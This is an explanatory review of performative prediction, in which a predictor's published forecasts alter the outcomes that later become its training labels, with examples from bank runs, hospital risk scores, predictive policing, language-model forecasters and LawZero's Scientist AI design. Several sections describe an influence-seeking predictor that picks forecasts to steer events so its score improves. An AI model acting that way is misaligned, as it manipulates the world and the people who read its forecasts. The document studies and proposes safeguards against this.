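# Keeping a predictor's own influence out of its training labels: provenance rules and randomized holdouts

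## How a predictor's outputs get into its training labels

A predictor is a system that gives probabilities for events and learns from how the events turn out. Examples include hospital risk scores, credit models, and the language models that researchers now train to forecast the news. Training compares each prediction with a label, the recorded outcome, and adjusts the predictor so that later predictions fall closer to the labels. This assumes that the prediction doesn't change the outcome. The assumption is safe for tomorrow's rain but not for a bank run, because depositors who read a forecast of one may withdraw their money.

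When the assumption fails, a predictor learns partly from its own past output. People have proposed several ways of preventing this, from discarding suspect labels to keeping a random share of forecasts secret. Each means losing either data or forecasts that somebody would have wanted. Following one forecast through this loop is the easiest way to see what these methods protect.

### From forecast to label and back

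*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's probability of a run on a certain bank. Some depositors see the forecast and take their money out. The withdrawals weaken the bank and make a run more likely. Someone later records whether the run happened, and that record becomes the training label. If it did happen, the predictor learns at the next retraining that banks with this sort of balance sheet tend to suffer runs, and it gives the next such bank a higher probability.

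The label does not show how much of the run the newspaper caused. Finding out would have to start with exposure, which means that a prediction reached someone or something able to affect its outcome, such as a depositor or a trading program. Exposure does not prove influence, since every reader may have ignored the forecast. An unaffected outcome is one that the forecast did not influence, and an influenced label is one taken from an outcome that the forecast may have changed.

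The training half of this loop already runs without human help. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents search the web every evening at 20:00 and give probabilities for about 500 questions due to resolve the next day. At 20:30 the next day, the system fetches the answers, turns them into rewards and updates the models. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also trains forecasters by learning "driven entirely by realized outcomes". By contrast, *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had already resolved, so nothing its model wrote in training could have affected the outcomes. *FutureWorld*'s questions are still open when its agents answer them. No forecast will alter the answer to one of its sample questions, whether the highest temperature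 in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, but a forecast of a share price could affect the price once people read it.

### The event with a forecast and without one

*Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, a paper on medical risk scores by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, separates two quantities that are both ordinarily called "the risk". If x is what the predictor knows about a case, f(x) is the probability of the event when no forecast is issued, and g(x, p) is its probability when the forecast p is issued. In the paper, g depends on the whole risk score rather than one patient's number, which allows for the possibility that one patient's score affects another's care. For a single isolated event, p is enough. If forecasts have no effect on the event, f and g are equal and the predictor's outputs don't influence its training labels.

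Data from before deployment come from f. Once every case gets a forecast, all new data come from g, and f becomes a counterfactual that nobody can observe, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues point out in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). Collecting more of the same data does not recover f, and even a complete record of the predictions may not. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang explain that an ordinary predictor gives only one p for each x, so in general no analysis can separate the effect of x on the outcome from the effect of p. They compare this to a regression on two perfectly correlated variables. Their exceptions include predictors whose outputs are partly random, but even then the effects can be separated only if someone has recorded the predictions.

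### One event, three answers

Suppose an event has probability f = 0.3 if the predictor publishes no forecast and g = 0.3 + 0.5p if it publishes the forecast p. Publishing a forecast of 0 leaves the probability at 0.3, and publishing a forecast of 1 raises it to 0.8. Which forecast should the predictor give?

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 if nobody sees the forecast. Squared error scores a forecast p as (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster with no influence on the event gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. An unseen forecast of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21, and any other forecast has a higher one.

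If the newspaper publishes 0.3 for many events of this kind, they occur at a rate of 0.45, and a predictor retrained on the outcomes predicts 0.45. Publishing that raises the rate to 0.525, the next round gives 0.5625, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6. A predictor that starts too high, at 0.9, falls to 0.75, then 0.675, and converges to the same value. If g is a + bp, then when retraining converges, it converges to a/(1 − b), here 0.3/0.5. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives this recursion and shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance by b, so retraining converges whenever b lies between −1 and 1.

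*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning for cases where the published forecast changes the distribution of the outcome. Its first example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants who look risky, which makes them more likely to default. The paper calls a predictor performatively stable if retraining on the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. It proves that retraining converges to such a predictor when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data are not too sensitive to the forecasts. In the running example, retraining leads to a stable forecast of 0.6. Liley and colleagues use the name "naive updating" for this procedure, which retrains on all observed outcomes as if the deployed predictor had not influenced them.

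When the newspaper prints 0.6, the event happens 60 percent of the time, so anyone who checks the newspaper's record will find it well calibrated. But before anybody forecast the event, its probability was only 0.3.

A predictor that accounts for its own influence when choosing p gives a third answer. The event happens with probability g, giving a squared error of (1 − p)², and doesn't happen with probability 1 − g, giving a squared error of p². The expected squared error is therefore g − 2gp + p². Substituting 0.3 + 0.5p for g cancels the p² terms and leaves 0.3 − 0.1p. This falls as p rises, so the published forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 1.0.

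| Published forecast p | Probability of the event, 0.3 + 0.5p | Expected squared error, 0.3 − 0.1p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When the prediction is 1.0, the event happens four times in five, so the prediction is off by 0.2, whereas 0.6 would have been exactly right. The prediction of 1.0 still gets the better score because expected squared error is the squared gap between p and g plus the event's variance, g(1 − g). Moving from 0.6 to 1.0 adds 0.04 to the first term and takes 0.08 off the second.

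### Bias and incentive

The forecasts 0.6 and 1.0 both depart from 0.3, but for unrelated reasons.

A predictor that drifts to 0.6 gains nothing from its influence, because each retraining only fits outcomes that have already occurred. The problem is bias in the labels, and replacing the influenced outcomes with unaffected ones returns the estimate to 0.3. A predictor that outputs 1.0 may have no mistaken estimates, even of f and g. Its problem is the objective, which gives a better score for making the event more predictable. This rewards influence, and a predictor that responds to the reward is influence-seeking, meaning that it chooses predictions partly for their effect on the outcome.

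Oesterheld and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the outcome distribution stays fixed while the predictor chooses p. If it does, the best report is that distribution, and repeating the procedure leads to a self-consistent forecast such as 0.6. If the distribution changes with p, the predictor can gain by moving it. Clean labels address the bias. Whether they also address influence-seeking depends on how training could produce a predictor that exploits g, which the arithmetic above does not determine.

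Minimizing expected loss can also push the forecast down. If the starting probability is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the expected loss becomes 0.2 + 0.1p, so the best published forecast is zero, although retraining would settle at 0.4. A weaker influence can produce a smaller distortion. With 0.3 + 0.2p, retraining settles at 0.375 and the loss-minimizing forecast is about 0.333, a gap of only about 0.04. Perdomo and colleagues give a biased-coin example with the same structure, in which the stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the influence. The optimal parameter grows without bound as ε approaches one half, which is the strength in the running example, where the forecast stops rising only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

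Changing the scoring rule can remove the reward in some settings. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found that proper scoring rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world, and constructed rules that avoid this in a model with audits. For settings without audits, Oesterheld and colleagues found that every strictly proper rule has cases in which the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one, and that under fairly mild assumptions the two almost never coincide. For yes-or-no events, they could design rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes then vary exponentially across probabilities, so a predictor might learn to be careful near 2/3 and careless near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly drawn influence, the best-scoring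 report missed the true distribution by an average Euclidean distance of 0.10. These results all assume a forecaster that already understands its influence and maximizes its score.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In the running example, the forecast moves the outcome closer to the prediction. Medical risk scores mostly move it further away, because people act on the warning to prevent what it predicts. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that such scores can appear less accurate when they succeed in preventing bad outcomes. Liley and colleagues then built a causal model of what happens when a hospital replaces an old score with a new one fitted to data that the old score had already changed. In their illustration, high estimated influenza risk motivates widespread vaccination, the following years show little influenza, and a naive update of the score makes vaccination look unnecessary.

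Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a numerical example, which they describe as somewhat exaggerated. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous high-blood-pressure complication of pregnancy, aspirin lowers the risk of it, and a score called ASPRE helps doctors decide who should get aspirin. Suppose that under normal care, with no score, 60 percent of patients with the same features x develop the condition, even though doctors already give aspirin to some of them. If the score flags the group and nearly all of them get aspirin, the risk drops to 2 percent. A model naively refit on this data would estimate the risk for similar patients at 2 percent. Doctors who see that figure have little reason to give these patients extra attention, and may even feel reassured, so the risk climbs to, say, 70 percent, which is higher than with no score at all. Here f is 60 percent, while g is 2 percent under the first score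 and 70 percent under the second.

A further refit would presumably estimate 70 percent and bring the aspirin back. Liley and colleagues prove that this alternation can continue forever. In their model, a higher score always brings more intervention, so repeated refitting has exactly one fixed point. If a small rise in the score near that point lowers the actual risk by at least as much, the scores never settle unless they start exactly there, and they end up alternating between two values. If the risk responds less strongly, the scores can converge, though the score they reach may be a poor one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a person whose risk is 50 percent untreated and 10 percent treated, with treatment in proportion to the score. A stable score might be 30 percent, which would prompt partial treatment and match the resulting risk.

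The size of these effects in working hospitals is harder to determine, because the figures come from simulations. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study by Akhil Vaid and colleagues of what happens when doctors act on predictive models in intensive care. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that a mortality model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after a single retraining, with sensitivity held at 90 percent. (Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly predicts will survive, and sensitivity is the share of deaths it correctly predicts.) A mortality model that the researchers built after a kidney-injury model had come into use lost 8 to 15 percent, so one predictor can influence the labels that another trains on.

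Self-defeating predictions are easier to notice because they visibly fail. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk more insidious, since everyone can mistake their success for proof that the outcome was unavoidable. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues construct an example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025). A model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for certain transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients whose predicted chance is above 10 percent. The patients go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts a zero percent chance for such patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) discusses more generally how models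 can do harm while their measured performance holds steady. It adds that if a model becomes worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment, that may be a sign of benefit. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a model's predictions have influenced its training labels.

### Ways back to 0.3

If a predictor's influence follows a known formula, it may be possible to subtract it. Hardt shows that three successive forecasts are enough in the linear case. In the running example, they are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The second step is half the first, so b is 0.5, and 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.3 recovers the original 0.3 without anyone withholding a forecast. This requires the event and people's response to stay the same between rounds. Hardt also shows that if either drifts, the ratio of the steps no longer isolates b, and drift is the usual reason for retraining.

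The alternative is to control which outcomes become labels. A provenance rule admits or rejects each label according to its recorded history, especially its exposure to the predictor's outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on a fixed dataset, which breaks the feedback loop at the retraining step because the predictor's deployed outputs never generate new training data. A randomized holdout withholds each forecast with some probability ε, the withholding rate, and provides outcomes that the withheld forecasts could not have affected. Exposure records log who or what received each prediction and when, so that the withheld cases can be identified later.

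## Rules that exclude outcomes the predictor may have affected

The crudest provenance rule discards every question that the predictor answered in public. Other rules keep only questions that resolved before the predictor's release, or only events that no forecast could plausibly affect, such as eclipses. An engineer could write any of these rules in a line of code, but each depends on different information and changes the mix of cases that the predictor learns from.

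### What the rules let in and throw away

A publication rule admits a label only if nobody able to affect the event saw the predictor's forecast before the event resolved. Applying it requires a timestamped list of every published forecast and a way to match forecasts to events that other people have worded differently. The rule misses influence that crosses from one question to another. If a newspaper prints a high probability of a run on one bank, customers of a similar bank may panic too. Because the newspaper printed no forecast for the second bank, a run there enters the training data as an unaffected outcome. The rule also wastes data, since a newspaper that prints the chance of rain every morning would lose all its rain labels.

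A date rule admits a label only if the event resolved before anyone could use the predictor. A forecast cannot change an event that is already over, so the rule requires only the predictor's release date and the date the outcome was settled, with no record of who read the forecasts. The settlement date can be hard to establish. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, built forecasting questions from news articles and found that articles sometimes report events late. They therefore use the article's publication date or a date that a language model proposes, whichever is earlier. This is cautious for their purpose, which is to keep later news out of the forecaster's reading, but risky for a date rule, because a date that is too early could admit an event that resolved after release.

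The date rule misses the influence of older versions of the predictor and of other organizations' predictors, which may have been in use for years. It also excludes everything that happens after release, so the amount of usable data it discards grows daily. This in effect freezes the dataset, which Bengio and colleagues propose doing deliberately.

A rule based on the type of event requires judging whether a forecast could affect the outcome, but it doesn't require a log or a calendar. The judgement is easy for eclipses and tides, which forecasts can't affect, but it can go wrong on events that look trivial. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) asked their model whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at that day's press conference with Emmanuel Macron. Trump largely decides the answer himself, and he could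 look up the forecast first. A strict rule can also exclude a lot of data. Of the 2,113 questions on which Afifi and colleagues trained their forecaster, 40 percent concern politics and 34 percent cryptocurrency and finance. Excluding both categories would remove about three quarters of the data, including most of what people want forecasts for.

Any one of these conditions is enough to make an outcome unaffected, so a designer can admit a label if the forecast stayed private, the event came before the forecast's release, or no forecast could have changed the outcome. This rule restores the rain labels, but it also admits any label that even one of the three tests wrongly passes.

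### Which cases are left

Newspapers print forecasts about banks that seem to be in trouble, so discarding the published cases leaves a training set of mostly healthy banks. Suppose the predictor can tell from balance sheets that 800 of 1,000 banks are sound and 200 are weak.

| Kind of bank | Number | Chance of a run with no forecast | Forecasts published | Banks left | Expected runs among those left |
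|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 2% | 80 | 720 | 14.4 |
| Weak | 200 | 30% | 180 | 20 | 6 |

About 20 of the remaining 740 banks suffer runs, or 2.8 percent. Without any forecasts, 76 of the full 1,000 would have, or 7.6 percent. Although every label in the reduced set is clean, its run rate is too low by a factor of almost three.

An analyst can correct for this by weighting each case by one over its chance of staying unexposed. Weak banks had a 10 percent chance, so each of the 20 counts ten times. Sound banks had a 90 percent chance, so each of the 720 counts about 1.11 times. The weighted runs come to 60 + 16 = 76, the correct total. The estimate is noisier than it would be with all the data, because the standard error on the weak banks' 30 percent is about 10 percentage points with 20 banks, compared with about 3 with the full 200.

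The repair relies on the overlap condition: every kind of case the predictor will have to forecast must have some chance of being unexposed, or P(unexposed | x) > 0 for every x. If the paper had printed forecasts about all 200 weak banks, there would be no unexposed weak banks to reweight. The predictor would still produce a number for the next weak bank by extrapolating from sound banks, but nobody could check that number against the training data. A rule based on the type of event breaks the overlap condition by design, since data on eclipses can't teach a predictor how depositors behave. A date rule breaks it for anything that didn't exist before the release, such as a new kind of account.

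Date rules also introduce a subtler bias when questions have deadlines. For example, 100 questions might be asked in January about whether various events will happen by the end of December, each event having a 30 percent chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. If the predictor is released at the end of June, about 15 questions will have resolved yes by then, and the other 85 will still be open. A rule that keeps only resolved questions admits just those 15, so the predictor learns that such events always happen. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues guarded against this in their test set by keeping only questions whose originally scheduled closing date had passed when they built it. They describe no such restriction for their training set.

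Even with overlap, the weights can be misleading. Weighting relies on the assumption that, among banks with the same balance sheet, only chance determines which ones the paper covers. Suppose half of the 200 weak banks are the subject of a rumor that reporters have heard but that is missing from the predictor's data. With no forecast, runs would hit 50 percent of the rumored banks and 10 percent of the others, for an average of 30 percent. The paper prints forecasts about 90 of the rumored banks and 10 of the others. Half of the weak banks remain, so there is still overlap, but only 10 of those are rumored and 90 are not. The expected number of runs among them is 5 + 9 = 14, so the predictor learns a rate of 14 percent instead of 30. If someone had recorded the rumor, an analyst could correct for it. Otherwise, the surest protection is to choose at random which forecasts to print, as a randomized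 holdout does.

### Patients with a score but no treatment

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why hospitals where doctors see a risk score for every patient can't use the untreated patients as a "natural holdout" of outcomes unaffected by the score. In the pre-eclampsia example, f already reflects the aspirin that doctors prescribe without a score, so hospitals can't estimate f from a group in which nobody got aspirin. Doctors also choose whom to leave untreated based partly on information that the score doesn't include.

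An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 pregnant patients have identical recorded features. Half look unwell to the doctor and have an 80 percent risk of pre-eclampsia if untreated. The other half look well and have a 20 percent risk. Aspirin halves the risk in both groups. With no score, doctors treat half of the patients who look unwell. We then expect 10 cases among the 25 treated patients, 20 among the 25 who look unwell but go untreated, and 10 among the 50 who look well, so f is 40 percent. Now suppose all 100 patients get a high score, so doctors treat everyone who looks unwell. The 50 untreated patients have a risk of 20 percent, which is half of f. It is also well below 50 percent, the average risk across all 100 patients if nobody were treated.

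The score may have affected even a patient who received no prescription. A doctor who reads a high score may see the patient more often or order tests sooner, and the hospital may record none of it. Even complete treatment records wouldn't fully solve the problem. As Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out, if doctors always make the same decision for the same kind of patient, the data can't show what the other decision would have done. This is the overlap problem again, with treatment in place of exposure. If doctors' decisions vary, an analyst still has to account for whatever the doctors saw, which isn't in the records. Assigning aspirin at random would avoid this, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider it even worse than a holdout, because it forces a treatment on patients instead of leaving the choice to their doctors.

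The paper does accept one kind of natural holdout, the patients of a doctor who chose not to use the score. Those patients must resemble the wider population, and the doctor must practise much as other doctors would without the score. In the newspaper example, the equivalent would be a bank whose depositors never get the newspaper, not one whose depositors read the forecast and stayed calm.

### Discarding by probability in predictive policing

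If the designer knows how likely the predictor was to affect each label, a provenance rule can discard labels at random, more often where that likelihood was higher. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) develops such a rule for software that directs police patrols. Unlike a forecast of a bank run, a crime forecast may leave crime itself unchanged, but it determines where officers go, and officers can only discover crimes in places they visit. The paper calls these crimes "discovered incidents" to distinguish them from incidents that residents report.

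"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" models the feedback as an urn. Red balls stand for past incidents in neighborhood A and black balls for past incidents in neighborhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching neighborhood and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color. When the two neighborhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. When the rates differ, even if they are 10 and 11 percent, the share of balls for the neighborhood with more crime approaches 100 percent with probability 1.

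The correction is to draw a second ball and add a new one only if the two draws differ in color. If the officer goes to A on 90 percent of days, this rule discards 90 percent of the incidents found in A and 10 percent of those found in B. Incidents from A then enter the data at 0.9 × 0.1 times A's crime rate, and incidents from B at 0.1 × 0.9 times B's. Both multipliers are 0.09, so new balls are added in proportion to the true crime rates.

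Ensign and colleagues identify this as a variant of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a survey method that weights each observation by one over its chance of selection, as in the bank example. Weighting would keep all the data, while discarding throws away 82 percent of discovered incidents with equal crime rates and a 90–10 split. But discarding changes only what goes into the software, so a police department can apply it without modifying the software itself. Neither method can help if the officer never visits B.

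To test the correction, they used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. Based on estimated drug use in the two neighborhoods with the most recorded incidents, the one with more incidents should get 56.7 percent of patrols. When the urn used only discovered incidents, that share converged to 100 percent. With the correction, it appeared to converge to the right share. Adding reported incidents without the correction reduced the error but didn't remove it. The researchers also ran PredPol, a system used by American police departments, in 300 one-year simulations. Its uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run. With the correction, they stayed around the correct ratio but were still noisy.

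These results assume that discovered and reported incidents both track the true crime rate, and the solution may not work otherwise, according to the paper. Later research gives reason to doubt this assumption. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. Its predictions still missed districts where people report fewer crimes. Excluding crimes discovered by patrols therefore removes the bias that patrols introduce, but can leave bias from uneven reporting.

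There is little field evidence. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which Brantingham and colleagues found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial didn't cover long-term use, when feedback would have had time to build up. In their own 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found feedback loops both in predictive policing and in the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to over-policing of White neighborhoods, unlike in earlier studies.

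*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024), which has two authors from the policing-software company SoundThinking, calls it unclear whether the filter applies to systems with inputs that don't come from police activity, such as holidays, weather and the locations of liquor stores. But the urn's problem is in its labels, so a model that used only liquor-store locations as inputs could still learn where patrols had been if it trained on crimes that patrols found. SoundThinking's system mostly models types of crime that citizens report, which answers the concern better, though the Bogotá simulation showed the limits of relying on citizen reports.

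### How language-model forecasters choose their questions

Developers of language-model forecasters filter their training questions heavily by date to keep the model from learning the answer before it makes its forecast, either from memory or from the articles it reads, rather than to exclude outcomes the model may have affected. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains only on events that came after the public release of its base model, the existing language model it starts from, so that the model can't have memorized the outcomes. Chandak and colleagues train on events only up to the month of their base model's release and save later events for testing.

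| Work | Training questions | Date filter |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel, Franklin and colleagues | 10,000 from Polymarket, with 100,000 synthetic ones in a further experiment | Headlines from before the prediction date; one pass in chronological order |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 written from news | Events up to April 2025; articles from at least a month before resolution |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 written from news | Predictions dated July 2024 to January 2025, on events after the base model's knowledge cutoff |
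| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Forecast dates and resolutions after the base model's release |
| *AlphaBet* | 1,028 events from Polymarket | Forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, after the base model's release in July 2025 |

Training only on events after the base model's release reverses the date rule described earlier. The finished forecaster can't have affected those events, but the base model could have, since anyone could ask it about them. The effect of one open model among many is probably tiny, though nobody has measured it. Chandak and colleagues' questions had resolved by the time their base model, Qwen3, came out in April 2025. Those in *Future-as-Label*, which also starts from a Qwen3 model, probably had too. Both sets therefore roughly satisfy the date rule as a by-product.

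The questions are far from a random sample of events. Chandak and colleagues generated about 745,000 candidates and kept 7 percent, after removing invalid questions, questions with numerical answers and others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that yes-or-no questions written from news articles tend to be about things that happened. Afifi and colleagues require at least $5,000 of trading and a market price between 10 and 90 percent on the forecast date. *AlphaBet* takes its questions from the collection described in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out events that last a week or less, attract little trading or have too little news coverage. These filters make sense for teaching a model to forecast, but they also favor contested questions with an audience, where a published forecast seems most likely to affect the outcome. Every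 Polymarket question also has a public forecast, its market price, which may have affected the outcome even if no language model did.

None of these dataset descriptions includes a record of whether the model's own forecasts reached anyone. *Forecast-Dojo* can log the model's searches and answers, and Afifi and colleagues release a record of each training attempt, but these logs cover what the model read and predicted, not who read the predictions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues describe real-world outcomes as "independent of the model", giving elections and court decisions as examples, and say they did not evaluate feedback loops from deployment. A full record would be impossible for some forecasters, such as the model Chandak and colleagues have released, because anyone can download it and run it privately.

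The omission does little harm when developers train on old questions, but some systems now learn from current ones. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a forecaster that answers questions about current news and updates its parameters once the events resolve, much as *FutureWorld* does. The system also analyzes the forecaster's failures to pose harder questions about its weak points. The predictor's past errors therefore affect which cases it learns from next, even if no outsider reads a forecast.

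Developers who use only resolved questions will run into the problem later. Chandak and colleagues note that a fixed set of questions loses value as newer base models are trained on data from after those questions resolved, so developers have to keep moving to later events. Suppose developers release a forecaster in January and start work on a successor in December, using a base model trained on news up to June. They need events from after June to avoid memorized answers, but events from before January to avoid outcomes that the first forecaster may have influenced, and no event meets both conditions. They could use a publication rule instead, but only if someone had recorded where the first model's forecasts went.

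## Training on a fixed dataset

In their July 2026 proposal for a system called the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues close the dataset before the predictor's release and add restrictions well beyond a cut-off date. They belong to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system in November 2026 as still under construction, so the case for it rests on a design and a mathematical argument rather than on tests of a finished system.

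### What the rule forbids

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. To calculate one, you list the possible explanations, give each a prior weight, and reweight them by how well each explains the data. Suppose troubled banks suffer runs either 30 percent or 60 percent of the time, with equal prior weight on each explanation. If the dataset contains ten such banks and three runs, the 30 percent explanation ends up with about 86 percent of the weight, and the probability of a run at the next bank is 34 percent. The calculation uses only the prior weights and the ten records, so the result doesn't depend on what depositors do after they read the forecast.

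A real system can only approximate the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also restrict the training process. Under their Requirement 3.36, the training objective, the model's update rule and the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) may not reward or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying it.

The part about checkpoints matters even if no new label enters training. Suppose one checkpoint forecasts 0.6 for the bank in the running example and another forecasts 1.0. The developer publishes forecasts from both for a month, each for its own set of similar banks, and keeps the checkpoint with the lower squared error. The expected errors are 0.24 and 0.20, so the developer keeps the one that forecasts 1.0. On outcomes from before deployment, when the probability of a run was 0.3, the errors would have been 0.30 and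 0.70, and the developer would have kept the other. The selection favored the checkpoint whose forecasts had more influence on outcomes, even though the dataset stayed frozen.

### Claims, observations and interventions

Most text records what somebody said, which may be false. LawZero would therefore label every record before training as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations include measurements, the output of executed code and proven statements. A communication act records that a named source said something, where and when. The predictor then has to infer from all the evidence whether the claim is true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with pages claiming that the earth is flat. With this labeling, a predictor would learn about the people who wrote the pages and needn't change its beliefs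 about the earth's shape.

The same treatment helps with a predictor's own words. If a thousand websites repeat its warning about a bank, the next dataset contains a thousand records of people repeating a warning and no additional evidence that the bank is failing. But if the warning causes a run, the run enters the dataset as a factual observation because it really happened. The labels also identify who made a claim but not who was exposed to it.

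The predictor accounts for the effects of its forecasts by treating each release as an intervention, written do(·), which means that a quantity is set from outside rather than observed. Newspapers print forecasts about troubled banks, so observing that the newspaper printed 0.6 is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If the printed number is instead set to 0.6 from outside, it is not evidence about the bank's past and can only affect what happens next.

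A single predictor Q can then estimate the probability of a run without a forecast and with one. If y is the run and x is what the predictor knows about the bank, Q(y | x, do(no prediction)) estimates f and Q(y | x, do(p)) estimates g. In the running example, the correct answers are 0.3 and 0.3 + 0.5p. Software outside the predictor chooses which p to publish, looking for one that remains correct after publication.

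Training on such questions could itself create a reason to steer. Suppose the predictor works through an imagined chain of events in which it releases p, depositors react, and a run follows with probability g. Training normally traces the error back through every link of this chain to adjust the forecast. If the calculation treats g as dependent on p, raising the forecast always lowers the expected squared error in the running example, so training pushes p toward 1. If the calculation holds g fixed, the slope of the error is 2(p − g), so training moves p toward g and stops when they are equal, at 0.6. Bengio and colleagues require that no training signal pass back through the released forecast, which removes the push toward 1. Getting 0.3 requires asking about the case with no forecast.

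They also describe an objective that keeps beliefs about the past separate from predictions about the future:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Here D is the fixed dataset. Q_past contains the predictor's beliefs about the data, its causes and the mechanisms behind it, and Q_future contains its predictions about later events, including the effects of deployment. The operator sg, short for stop-gradient, treats a quantity as a constant during an update. In the running example, Q_past includes the strength of depositors' reaction to published warnings, which is 0.5. J_future trains the forecast for next month's bank to agree with that figure, but can't change the figure to make the forecast fit better. Bengio and colleagues consider this construction sufficient for Requirement 3.36, but have not yet analyzed whether it also satisfies the stricter mathematical condition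 they call consequence-invariant training.

It is unclear how a predictor could learn the figure of 0.5 from a dataset that closed before anyone read the predictor's forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking it during training what the probability would be "if you were to output q", but they call answering such questions accurately an open problem. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without either taking actions or making causal assumptions. One commenter replied that such assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly. But timing helps little with forecasts, because a forecast comes before the run whether or not it causes the run.

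Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the dataset. These experiments could show how people respond to forecasts when little is at stake, but applying the results to a real panic would take a further assumption. If the data can't settle how forecasts affect outcomes, the predictor should average over the possibilities. Suppose the data fit equally well with a probability of 0.3 whatever the forecast and with a probability of 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. For a published forecast of 0.6, the true probability would be either 0.3 or 0.6, and the predictor's answer of 0.45 would be wrong in both cases.

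### Consequence-invariance and the random walk

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict Brazil's World Cup results and can do so by predicting a loss and then throwing the game. LawZero uses the term "consequence-invariant training" for training in which the effects of deploying a predictor play no part in selecting or updating it, so training doesn't reward a predictor for making its own predictions come true. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compares the Scientist AI's predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. Unlike a weather model's forecasts, though, the Scientist AI's forecasts might change what they describe.

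The mathematical definition uses symmetry. Suppose two futures are equally likely given everything known beforehand. If training does not favor either one, swapping them throughout should not affect it. Bengio and colleagues consider every such swap σ that preserves the prior probabilities and leaves the past unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every σ. A training process is consequence-invariant if, for every σ, the probability of updating from an old predictor to a new one stays the same when σ is applied to both.

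They prove that the exact posterior has this property. A predictor that answers 50 percent to every question has it too, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. They impose the condition on the training process and not on each intermediate predictor, because a randomly initialized network will almost certainly violate it. They concede that outsiders would find the condition hard to verify from a system's behavior, and they hope to design objectives that satisfy it by construction.

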